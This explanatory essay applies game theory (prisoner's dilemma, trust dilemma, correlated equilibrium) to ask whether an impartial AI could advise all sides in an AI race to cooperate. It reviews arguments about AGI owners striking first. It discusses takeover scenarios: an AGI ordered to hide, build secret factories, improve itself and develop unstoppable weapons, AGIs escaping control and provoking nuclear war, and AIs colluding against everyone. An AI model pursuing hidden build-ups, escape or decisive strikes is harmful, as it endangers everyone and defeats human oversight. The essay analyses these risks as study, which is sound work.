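# Could an impartial AI recommend a cooperative strategy that every side in an AI race would accept?

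## What would count as a strategy that everyone could be advised to follow?

In an AI race, several companies and states develop more and more capable AI systems, each partly for fear of what happens if another gets there first. The American companies in the present race include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese developers are some months behind, and the US government, which does not want to lose its lead over them, has so far favoured speed. Several of the competitors say that the pace is dangerous. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Four days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed obstacles to acting on that agreement, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit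 of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

An AI system that advised all of these parties at once might help if it could identify a course of action that each had reason to follow. Contributors to online forums raised this possibility in 2024 and again in 2026, the second time in replies to the post *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. Whether such a course of action exists depends on what it would have to achieve. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has exact terms for most of these requirements.

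Restraint means developing AI at less than full speed for the sake of safety. It can mean pausing, which is stopping for some period, or pacing, which is advancing only as fast as the developer's safety work does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing, arguing that risk prevention needs time to keep up.

A party that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Anthropic took that risk at the end of 2026 by delaying the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called that very substantial, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese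 models. Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line highlighted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. It is unclear how much a short delay hurts a company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise proves little either way.

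The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Between states, the worry becomes military. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a halt on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) on the grounds that a halt by the US alone would give China an enormous advantage.

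### Two small games

A party is any company or state that decides for itself how fast to develop AI. In the simplest case there are two parties, A and B, and each chooses between restraint and racing, which means developing AI at full speed and accepting whatever risk that brings. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, judged by everything that party cares about, including profit, security, prestige and the chance of a disaster. That chance depends on how the parties act. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the view that AI development is like a throw of dice, with a fixed probability of catastrophe. If he is right, the danger is greater when both parties race than when both hold back, and the payoffs have to reflect that.

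The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and because the game is symmetric, so does B. Two parties that reason correctly therefore end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

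A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, since either party can go from 3 to 5 by racing. A race by one party only is not an equilibrium either, because the other party can go from 0 to 1 by racing too. When both race, a party that stops alone falls from 1 to 0, so mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium.

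A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. In the same table, moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint is a Pareto improvement because both parties go from 1 to 3. Moving from A racing alone to mutual restraint is not, because A drops from 5 to 3, even though the total rises from 5 to 6. The disagreement outcome is what each party expects to get if they adopt no common strategy, which in this game is 1 each.

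In the second game, a trust dilemma (many authors call it a stag hunt), three of the numbers are different.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing alone now has a payoff of 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. One possible reason is that an AI system could escape human control and do catastrophic harm to everyone, including the winner of the race. A party that fears this enough would prefer mutual restraint to taking the lead. So if B restrains, A does better by restraining (4 rather than 3), and if B races, A does better by racing (2 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. The disagreement outcome is 2 each, assuming that without an agreement each party expects the other to race.

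Two quantities from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, show how the games differ. "Greed" is what a party gains by racing while the other restrains, compared with restraining together. "Fear" is what it loses by restraining while the other races, compared with racing together. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the trust dilemma, greed is 3 − 4 = −1 and fear is 2 − 0 = 2, so fear is the only motive for racing. This matters to anyone who hopes to help by giving advice, because reassurance can reduce fear but not greed.

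Writers disagree about which table better fits the actual race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a US-China race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because it threatens the survival even of the state that wins. Roussel and colleagues respond to critics of a moratorium who assume that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both tables are also crude. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply a general version of them to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and concede that restraint comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without deciding to, and that a real race has many rounds.

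### Four tests for a recommendation

A strategy, in the game theorist's sense, is a complete rule of conduct, such as "hold back as long as the others do, and race if they stop". A common strategy consists of one such rule for each party, and the rules may differ. For an adviser to recommend it to everyone, it should pass four tests:

1. Gain: every party does better under it than in its disagreement outcome.
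2. Self-enforcement: each party wants to comply as long as it expects the others to comply.
3. Checking: the parties can see a breach soon enough to respond to it.
4. Impartiality: the adviser can show the same advice, with its reasons, to all of them.

Gain, self-enforcement and checking have rough counterparts in the literature on war. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes from the political scientist James Fearon three explanations of why rational states might fight even though fighting destroys things both sides value. The stakes may be impossible to divide, so no settlement leaves both sides better off. Both sides may be unable to commit to a settlement. Or each may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Impartiality has no counterpart among these explanations because it concerns the adviser.

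The gain test is a little stricter than a Pareto improvement, which may leave some parties no better off and so with no reason to take part. The test is easy to pass when payoffs are symmetric, but real parties are unequal. Suppose A is ahead and expects 4 from an open race, while B expects 0. Mutual restraint would give each party 3, raising the total from 4 to 6, but A would refuse because it would lose a point. Askell and colleagues observe that cooperation becomes more likely if the parties can redistribute the gains. If B transfers 2 of its 3 points to A, as money, access or something else, A has 5 and B has 1, so both do better than in an open race.

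An agreement can also fail the test because of what the parties expect. Suppose A and B each believe they are ahead, so each expects 4 points from an open race. Together they want more than 8 points from an agreement that provides only 6, so no division will satisfy both. At least one of them is wrong about its prospects, but the agreement still fails. An adviser with better forecasts than either party could help, if both believed those forecasts.

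A recommended strategy is self-enforcing if it meets the Nash condition. The advice "restrain" fails this condition in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because if A trusts B to follow the advice, A can get a payoff of 5 by ignoring it. A rule that covers many rounds may do better, because a party that cheats in one round has to consider how the other will respond in later ones. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt. They also warn that very rapid progress in AI would make the race more like a single round, with little time for retaliation.

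How good the checking must be depends on the monitoring lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, and on how much a secret racer can gain in that time. If US companies are only a few months apart, a breach that stays hidden for three months could gain a company an entire lead. Present arrangements do not come close to catching breaches that quickly. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and that nobody outside will see the day the run begins, so rivals have only the company's word that it held back at all. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. But the auditors will monitor the safety of models, and a company could presumably satisfy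 them while training its next model at full speed.

Checking compliance raises two further problems. Askell and colleagues point out that an agreement to develop AI responsibly may not clearly define what counts as breaking it, in which case rivals could dispute compliance even if they could see all of each other's work. Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may expose secrets on which a state's security depends.

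Impartiality rules out advice that works only because each party hears something different. An adviser that told Washington that Beijing was about to stop, and told Beijing that Washington was, might slow both for a while, but it would lose all influence once they compared what they had been told. A common strategy can still require more of the leader than of a laggard, provided each can read what the other has to do and why. One reply to *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* adds a stricter condition, that for many actors to follow such guidance, they would need to be able to verify the reasoning across different AI systems. By that standard, a sound argument that only one side's experts can follow would not be enough.

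### An adviser and a mediator with power to act

An adviser can make recommendations but cannot act for the parties or punish them, so it can change only what they know and expect. Game theorists call a rule for making recommendations a correlated equilibrium if each party does best by following its recommendation when the others follow theirs. A mediator with power to act, by contrast, can make the parties' choices for them if they hand those choices over, or can reward and punish them.

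The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether a mediator can penalize racing or only advise against it. Suppose the mediator deducts 3 points from any party that races. A party that races alone then gets 2 points instead of 5, and if both race, each gets −2. A party that holds back gets 3 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and 0 rather than −2 if the other races, so each does best to hold back whatever it expects the other to do. An adviser can't change the original payoffs. However well it argues for restraint, a party that expects the other to follow the advice still gains 2 points by racing.

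Askell and colleagues compare two industries that police themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme among chemical companies. This may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. Two cases are not proof, but they suggest that good guidance works better when backed by a penalty. CNA lists no penalty for a company that misses the dates in the White House accord.

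It is harder to say who could impose the penalty on states. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. They put their hopes in verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. That would be enough in a trust dilemma, where a party doesn't want to race if it can see its rival holding back. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a party that sees its rival holding back still does best by racing, which earns it 5 points.

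### Existence, stability and adoption

People who argue about whether rivals can cooperate on AI often confuse three claims: that a good joint outcome exists, that it is stable, and that the parties will reach it. In the table for the prisoner's dilemma, a good joint outcome exists, at 3 each, but it is unstable. The trust dilemma has a stable one, at 4 each, but the parties may never reach it, because mutual racing is also stable and a party that is already racing has no reason to stop on its own.

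How much trust it would take can be worked out from a condition that Askell and colleagues state. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. In the trust dilemma, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, when p > 2/3.

When p is below two thirds, A does better to race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint would be better for A only if 3p > 5p + (1 − p). No probability satisfies this, so A does better to race however much it trusts B.

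More parties make the threshold harder to reach. Six companies signed the White House accord. Suppose six parties were in a trust dilemma where a single racer spoils restraint for the rest, and each party thought each of the other five was 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds threshold. Every party would then race, even though each expects each of the others to hold back and they all want the same outcome.

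Another obstacle to adoption, besides trust, is that there may be several stable outcomes. Roussel and colleagues describe two friends who favour different coffee shops but would each rather be together than in their own favourite. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the analysis doesn't determine which one they will choose, or even whether they will both go to the same one. Parties that all wanted an agreement on AI could likewise fail to settle on its terms.

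Keeping the claims apart also makes it easier to see what a given argument can prove. The objection that a moratorium is hopeless because each state would gain by breaking it is about stability. A model in which states do not gain by breaking it is a fair reply to that objection, but not to the objection that the rivals would never sign. Roussel and colleagues note that a policy may have to be in a state's interest to be feasible, but can still fail when it is, for instance because nobody can verify compliance. The public statements of September 2026 are some evidence that company leaders see a better joint outcome than the present race, but rather weak evidence that they will reach it.

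According to one reply to *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, the whole difficulty is adoption. The reply argues that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a poor idea, but lack the capability to coordinate the world. If that is right, an adviser that only found the correct strategy would be telling many of its listeners what they already believe. It would also have to persuade each of them that the others would act on it.

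## Why have some doubted that such a strategy exists?

Some writers on AI risk suspect that there is no good strategy for an adviser to recommend. Seth Herd, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them), set out the reasons as a chain of premises in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He supposed that alignment succeeds and asked what the owners of the resulting systems would then do to one another. His argument concerns a later stage of the race, when several parties already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. At that stage, they are choosing whether to attack each other rather than how fast to develop AI.

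### From obedient AI to a first strike

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from their owners. He argues that people who run AGI projects like power and rate their own values somewhat above those of humanity as a whole. They will also have a technical excuse, because an AGI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that acts on good values of its own, and its owners can correct it when they find mistakes. If he is right, an AGI's owner will decide whether it attacks anyone.

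The first owner of AGI could in principle prevent trouble by stopping everyone else from developing it, which writers on AI safety call a pivotal act. Herd thought the owner probably wouldn't. If AI improves gradually, an early AGI would have no miracle weapon. It would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then watch the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A company's leaders might not dare to try. A government might try, but then the danger of nuclear war would be greater.

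If nobody stops AGI from spreading, more and more owners will have it, and their systems will become able to improve themselves. Any owner could then order its AGI to hide, build automated factories, make itself more intelligent and work on weapons until it has one that the others can't stop. The factories could be underground, or far from Earth if underground isn't safe enough. Herd thinks whoever does this first probably wins, partly because explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to prevent. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once by a growing number of owners.

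The argument depends mostly on the game being played only once. If the parties played the earlier prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, a party that cheated would gain 2 points once and lose 2 points in every later round in which the victim refused to cooperate. A decisive strike removes that deterrent because it leaves nobody to retaliate. The rule "hold back as long as the others do" therefore offers no protection against an opponent whose first breach ends the game.

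The growing number of players makes peace even harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 1% chance of striking each year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody strikes in a given year is 0.99⁹, or 91%, with nine owners and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, with 100. Over ten years, the chance of unbroken peace is about 40% with nine owners and about 1 in 23,000 with 100. Real owners would react to one another, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. When a commenter in another discussion suggested a balance of power among 100 AGIs, Herd thought it would be too unstable to last more than a few years.

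The owners would also differ in character. Replying to a comment, Herd wrote that the biggest problem may be that the worst actor tends to attack first and so gets control of the future, while more ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction even when an aggressive move could win. This is plausible, but it fits badly with the game he chose, the prisoner's dilemma. An owner who would rather live in peace than win by mass killing is in something closer to a trust dilemma, where it would strike only out of fear of being attacked. Herd's scenario mixes the two games, because most owners may want peace if they can have it, but one who doesn't is enough to ruin it.

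### Would superhuman advice help?

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on Herd's post, pointed out that every major participant would have superhuman advice. Even an AGI that only follows orders should warn its owner when an order is likely to end in disaster, and designers would presumably build it to do so. Dearnaley concluded that the AGIs would advise all their owners to cooperate if treating the contest as winner-take-all is likely to lead to disaster and there is a cooperative approach with better results. Herd answered that he was not sure such an approach exists.

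The first condition may not hold, because a disaster for most owners need not be one for the winner. Dearnaley's advisers are also not impartial, since each serves one owner. A truthful adviser to a ruthless owner might have to report that striking first was the owner's best option.

In a separate exchange with Herd, another commenter argued that a better approach must exist because war is wasteful, so there is always some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. On this view, owners of AGI would merge their interests in proportion to their power, and better information technology would make them transparent enough to trust each other. Herd replied that a party can sometimes get more of what it wants by eliminating the other. War destroys a lot in the short run, but a winner who cares mainly about the distant future loses little from that destruction and gains control of nearly everything.

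A calculation shows how both of them could be right. Suppose the future is worth 100 to whoever controls it, and a war would destroy 10, leaving 90 for the winner and nothing for the loser. Two equal owners could split the future peacefully and get 50 each. If the one that strikes first wins 80% of the time, it expects 0.8 × 90 = 72, and the other expects 0.2 × 90 = 18. Without a deal, each is equally likely to strike first, so each expects 45. The peaceful split is therefore better for both, as the commenter said, but it is unstable because either owner can expect 72 instead of 50 by striking while the other keeps the deal. The split is stable only if a first strike wins less than 56% of the time (50 ÷ 90).

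The temptation to strike grows with the number of owners. If ten owners share the future equally, each gets 10, and striking all the others is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 11%. With 100 owners, a chance of just over 1% is enough. These thresholds assume an owner who cares only about its share and considers a failed strike no worse than getting nothing. An owner who dreads retaliation, or who would hate to win this way, would need much better odds or would never strike.

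Herd's doubt is therefore mainly about self-enforcement, since advice by itself cannot remove the gain from striking first. Abundance might reduce that gain. A note in *Seth Herd's Shortform* compares AGIs to genies that two rivals are hunting for. If both rivals find one, the likely result is a standoff that encourages attack, because a creative offensive wish will probably get around any number of defensive ones. But Herd adds that genies can also serve peace and grant enormous wealth. A commenter recommended that he read the technology theorist Eric Drexler, who bases a case for sharing on such gains. However, wealth makes peace more attractive than conquest only to the extent that a conqueror could not have the same wealth afterwards, or no longer needs it. A share can satisfy an owner who wants security and comfort, but not one who wants the whole future to follow a particular ideology.

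### Is a first strike really decisive?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that two of the premises in Herd's post, that striking first wins and that pivotal acts are too difficult, contradict each other. To win, the first attack must also prevent anyone from building a new AI that could displace the winner, which makes it a pivotal act. If such acts are too difficult, striking first doesn't win.

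Herd conceded that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but he now worried that nobody decent would use them in time. A pivotal act in a gradual transition is likely to be bloody, so responsible owners would put it off, and the worst actor may end up performing it. This reply rescues the argument but changes it, because the original version implied that an early AGI would find it close to impossible to stop the spread, while the revised version treats this as possible but unpleasant. A few days after posting, Herd added that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt it even if it is risky. If they succeed, the game with ever more players will never begin.

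The commenter Noosphere89 disputed the premise that offence wins, arguing that biotechnology comes closest to favouring attackers so heavily and that there is little reason to assume every other field resembles it. The growth that Herd fears also helps defenders, who can improve their AGIs and build factories too. This matters most when there are many owners. Suppose one of 100 equal owners secretly doubles its resources every six months, while the rest take a year to double theirs. It would have to keep this hidden for about 6.6 years to draw level with the other 99 combined. The objection fails, however, if some weapon lets a much smaller force win.

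Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, writes that such a weapon would have to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that a party would have to be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, since a country can do little against a launch except threaten to retaliate. But they require scarce uranium and are difficult to develop, which is why states have been able to keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, Tyre argues, the world would have very little hope of controlling the weapons' spread or use.

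Tyre expects a weapon of the dangerous kind to appear because attackers choose how to attack. Defenders may be secure against cyberattacks, drones and engineered diseases and still lose to something they did not anticipate. Even if defence has the advantage when powerful AI first appears, the next generation of AI may bring new weapons within months that shift the balance. He therefore thinks the world probably needs something like a pivotal act, carried out by one project, a state or a coalition of states.

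Tyre also describes conditions under which a common strategy would work: defence is strong, the most capable AI is not far ahead of the second best, and the AI systems do not collude against everyone else. Tyre suggests that many agents could then jointly punish anyone who broke a norm against destruction. Each agent would want to support this arrangement because it could not expect to overthrow it. The strategy would be self-enforcing in the strict sense, and an adviser could recommend it openly to everyone. So Tyre's argument against cooperation would fail if its assumptions about weapons turned out to be wrong.

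History gives some reason to think that defenders might survive even when attackers have powerful weapons. Tyre reports a reader's objection that Russia could attack Ukraine by any means it liked and still failed to crush it. German submarines badly hurt Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Tyre is unsure what to make of this. He suggests that aggressors usually want to take things rather than annihilate their victims, and that people remember evenly matched conflicts because one-sided ones end quickly or never start. He guesses that AGIs would fight to the death more often if they aimed to prevent future competition. He may be right, but then the argument depends as much on why AGIs would go to war as on what weapons they would have.

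Later work has not settled whether attack or defence has the advantage. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) agree that an attacker who wins in a single field might break the whole defence. They add that defenders would have to obey the law while attackers would not, although defenders might have more money, staff and help from the authorities. They conclude that the balance is uncertain, and acknowledge that current understanding relies on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments because there are no historical examples of such a conflict. Herd and Tyre rely on the same kinds of evidence, which is a reason to be cautious about confident claims that the first strike wins.

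The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes reached a conclusion similar to Herd's, but with a different attacker in mind. As Herd summarizes it, Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* is mainly about AGIs that nobody controls, which might attack before society has secured its networks, above all by provoking a full nuclear exchange. Herd finds this less likely because he expects instruction-following to work. An agreement among owners would not bind an AGI that had escaped their control. But owners who feared such an AGI would have a common enemy, since none of them would gain from its victory. The danger Byrnes describes therefore gives rivals a stronger motive to cooperate than Herd's does, even if it is no easier to survive.

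### Could the number of owners stay small?

Nuclear deterrence is the closest thing to a working example of peace among parties that could destroy each other. Herd raised it as a counterargument to his own view, noting that the world has survived it so far, but with only nine participants. One commenter countered that each additional participant makes deterrence stronger, because everyone else is a natural ally against an aggressor.

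That reply works if the others survive the first strike and know who ordered it. Herd pointed out in the separate exchange that an attacker could hide its role, or set two rivals against each other with a disguised attack. Nuclear deterrence may itself be less secure than it was. Tyre mentions that machine learning could help locate the submarines states rely on to retaliate. The Cold War shows that a few states can keep the peace when each can strike back. It provides little evidence about weapons that would leave victims unable to retaliate, since no state has faced an opponent that had them.

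Governments might prevent a world of 100 owners from arising. Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argues that states will want to control AGI once they see it as a route to power. Although the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, both wanted few nuclear powers, and they cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China could do the same for AGI, offering other countries a share of the wealth and enforcing the rules through surveillance and software intrusion. Herd writes that past government controls greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, somewhat slowed the spread of missile technology, and failed to contain cryptography.

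AGI could be hard to control, more like cryptography than uranium. Herd accepts that it is much harder to stop software and techniques at a border than to control companies within one. Herd also accepts that a treaty would have to start early and would be harder to enforce if AGI needed little computing power. Government control would also concentrate power and could turn a race between companies into a more hostile race between states. Such an arrangement limits the number of competitors without making the remaining ones trust each other.

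The number could also stay small because one party wins outright. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says current evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated rise in AI capability, which would leave rivals no time to acquire comparable systems. It considers a private company the least likely winner, since a government has far more hard power from the start and can monitor the company or seize it. A government's own project does not face these limits. A party that expected to win this way might see no need for a common strategy.

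*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* disputes the case for letting one AGI team forcibly shut down all the others, calling the arguments flawed and the conclusion harmful to institutions that adopt it. In terms of the games, the harm is that rivals who know a project plans to shut them down by force have a reason to hurry, and perhaps to attack first.

After the discussion, Herd wrote that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. He thought humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human had thought of or argued for convincingly. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, promise to share the benefits, and use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. In this plan, the AGI is a mediator with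 power to act. Its advice might convince those first few people, but everyone else would comply because they were forced to or because they were promised a share of the benefits.

By February 2026 Herd was more hopeful. Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* proposes making AIs better at strategy so that they might help bring about a pause. In a comment on it, Herd imagined someone asking a future chatbot whether to slow progress toward AGI. He expected it to say yes, because the leading experts disagree so sharply that carrying on means accepting at least a 20% chance of catastrophe. Such an answer would require sound general reasoning but no great strategic skill. He then recalled his earlier worry that there was no cooperative strategy that an impartial system could recommend to everyone, and described himself as "far from sure and hopeful that they do". The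 comment is weak evidence that such a strategy exists, because Herd did not name one or say which of his earlier premises he had dropped.

### When the doubt would hold

This doubt is justified only if a first strike is likely enough to win and leaves the victims unable to retaliate strongly enough to make the attacker regret it. If they can, the owners are in a repeated contest, and the threat of retaliation can support peace. The attacker must also be able to prepare without the others noticing in time. Secrecy matters much more if a small owner needs years to catch up than if a weapon is quick to build.

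The argument holds only if at least one AGI owner prefers a probable victory to a secure share of a peaceful future. This might be false for years if a few cautious governments are the only owners, but would almost certainly be true of somebody if there were hundreds. The argument therefore assumes that AGI will spread and that every attempt to stop the spread will fail or come too late. It also assumes that AGI will be obedient, since one that refused to plan a massacre would be no use to an owner who wanted one.

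None of this rules out an agreement before AGI spreads. Herd's dilemma begins once many parties have AGI, so parties that see it coming have a reason to hold back now. Herd counted this among the arguments against his own scenario, since people who come to believe in it will work harder to prevent it. But the same belief can also speed up the race. If the first strike wins, getting AGI first is a great advantage, and a party that is slightly ahead may decide to speed up. Whether the parties slow down or speed up depends on how each rates its own chance of being first and whether it believes the others would stop if it stopped.

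## What can advice change in a game, and what can it not?

An adviser can change what the parties believe, but not their payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann worked out how much changing beliefs alone can achieve among self-interested players. He introduced the idea, called correlated equilibrium, in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) and simplified it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

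### When a recommendation is worth obeying

Suppose an adviser picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each party only its own part. Nobody has to obey, but each party can use its recommendation to update the odds on what the others have heard. The adviser's rule is a correlated equilibrium if, given those odds, no party can expect to do better by disobeying any recommendation it might receive while the others obey.

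For two parties, write p(a, b) for the probability that the adviser recommends action a to A and action b to B, and u(a, b) for A's payoff when they take those actions. A has reason to obey the recommendation a if, for every other action a′ open to it,

Σ p(a, b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) · u(a′, b).

Both sums run over all the actions b that B might have been told to take. The left side measures what A gets by obeying, and the right side measures what A gets by switching to a′ while B obeys. B has a condition of the same form, and the two together make up the obedience condition.

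Every Nash equilibrium meets the condition that no player gains by departing from the advice if the others follow it. If an adviser recommends one with certainty, each player knows what the others will do and has no reason to do something else. Some rules that mix several outcomes also meet the condition, and these can be better for everyone than any Nash equilibrium. In Aumann's 1974 version, players could learn more from the random event than what to do. He showed in 1987 that an adviser that only names an action to each player can bring about any pattern of behaviour that richer signals could.

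### Why no one obeys advice to restrain in a prisoner's dilemma

An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays the party more whatever the others do. Suppose a′ dominates a in this way, and move everything in A's obedience condition to one side:

Σ p(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

Every difference in square brackets is negative, and the probabilities are all zero or positive, so the sum can reach zero only if every p(a, b) is zero. In that case the adviser never recommends a. A rule that ever recommends a dominated action therefore can't be a correlated equilibrium.

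In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing dominates restraint, which costs A 2 points if B restrains and 1 point if B races. The condition for A to obey the advice "restrain" becomes

−2 · p(restrain, restrain) − 1 · p(restrain, race) ≥ 0,

which fails unless both probabilities are zero. The same holds for B. The only advice that both parties will follow is to race, and they would have done that anyway.

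Aumann gives an example of especially attractive advice that players would still reject. In his prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. If a coin toss decided each time who would defect and who would cooperate, each player would average 3, more than from cooperating together. But the player told to cooperate can always do better by defecting, so that player won't follow the advice.

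Under the assumptions of Aumann's main theorem, an adviser can't achieve more with forecasts, arguments or hints than with plain recommendations. The theorem assumes that the players start from the same probabilities, that each makes the choice it expects to be best for itself given what it knows, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, whatever information they have and wherever they got it, even if it came from a superhuman adviser. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result holds even without shared starting probabilities, because racing is better for each player whatever it believes about the rival.

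In other games, shared probabilities matter a lot. Aumann describes a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet two players with different starting beliefs can each expect to win 3 points, so at least one of them is wrong. An adviser could make a plan look good to both sides in an AI race by leaving such a disagreement uncorrected, but the plan would lose its appeal once the sides compared their forecasts.

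### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the parties know their own payoffs. If they have misjudged those payoffs, an adviser can do a lot. Aumann remarks that it makes sense to ask an expert about probabilities, but not about what to want. Suppose A values winning a race alone at 5 because it thinks its AI will stay under control, and an adviser convinces it that there is a chance x of a disaster that A would value at 0. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − x), which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint if x is above 40%. If A believes the risk is that high, the game becomes a trust dilemma for A. The adviser has changed A's beliefs without changing the facts. If A was already right about its payoffs, the adviser has nothing to correct.

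The proof also assumes that neither party can react to the other's choice. That assumption fails if an adviser approaches the two parties in secret and in random order, and waits for the first to make an irreversible choice before speaking to the second. The adviser recommends restraint to both, unless the first races, in which case it advises the second to race as well. A party that is advised to restrain itself doesn't know whether it is first. If it races, there is an even chance that the other can still respond, so it expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3 points, the same as from obeying. If racing while the other party holds back earned slightly less than 5 points, obeying would be strictly better. This scheme offers a way out of the dilemma, but it fits an AI race badly, because a company that holds back today can start racing next month, and the adviser would need to see a breach before the next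 party acts.

A deeper objection is that the comparison between obeying and disobeying assumes the rival will act the same way in either case. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider an AI system that plays a prisoner's dilemma against a near copy of itself. If it cooperates, its copy probably will too. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it, so under this theory the correlation is a reason to cooperate. Under causal decision theory it isn't, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a party using evidential decision theory would choose restraint if it thought there was at least a 5/7 chance (about 71%) that its rival would make the same choice.

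Two companies might come close to this case if they let copies of one AI system decide for them. They would not if they only consulted the system, because their leaders could hear the same advice and ignore it for different reasons. Philosophers also haven't settled which decision theory is correct, so a strategy that depended on evidential decision theory would persuade only parties that already accepted it.

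### Advice as a source of confidence

An adviser can do much more in the trust dilemma, because there the advice "restrain" satisfies the obedience condition. Restraint is worthwhile for a party only if it has two-thirds confidence that its rival will also show restraint, and it may lack grounds for that confidence.

A public recommendation can give each party grounds to expect restraint from the other. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate often do so by settling on an option that stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main station. An adviser can make one option stand out by recommending it publicly, even without offering a new argument for restraint. The recommendation works if each party expects the other to act on it. A secret message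 to A would do much less, because A wouldn't know what B had heard.

Public advice can also make the parties' behaviour move together, which matters more as their number grows. In the earlier example, six parties decided independently, so being 90% sure of each of the others was not enough, and a party needed to be about 92% sure of each. Suppose instead that a public recommendation would convince either all six or none, and that a party thinks it has a 90% chance of success. That party is then 90% sure that all five others will hold back, well above the combined probability it needs.

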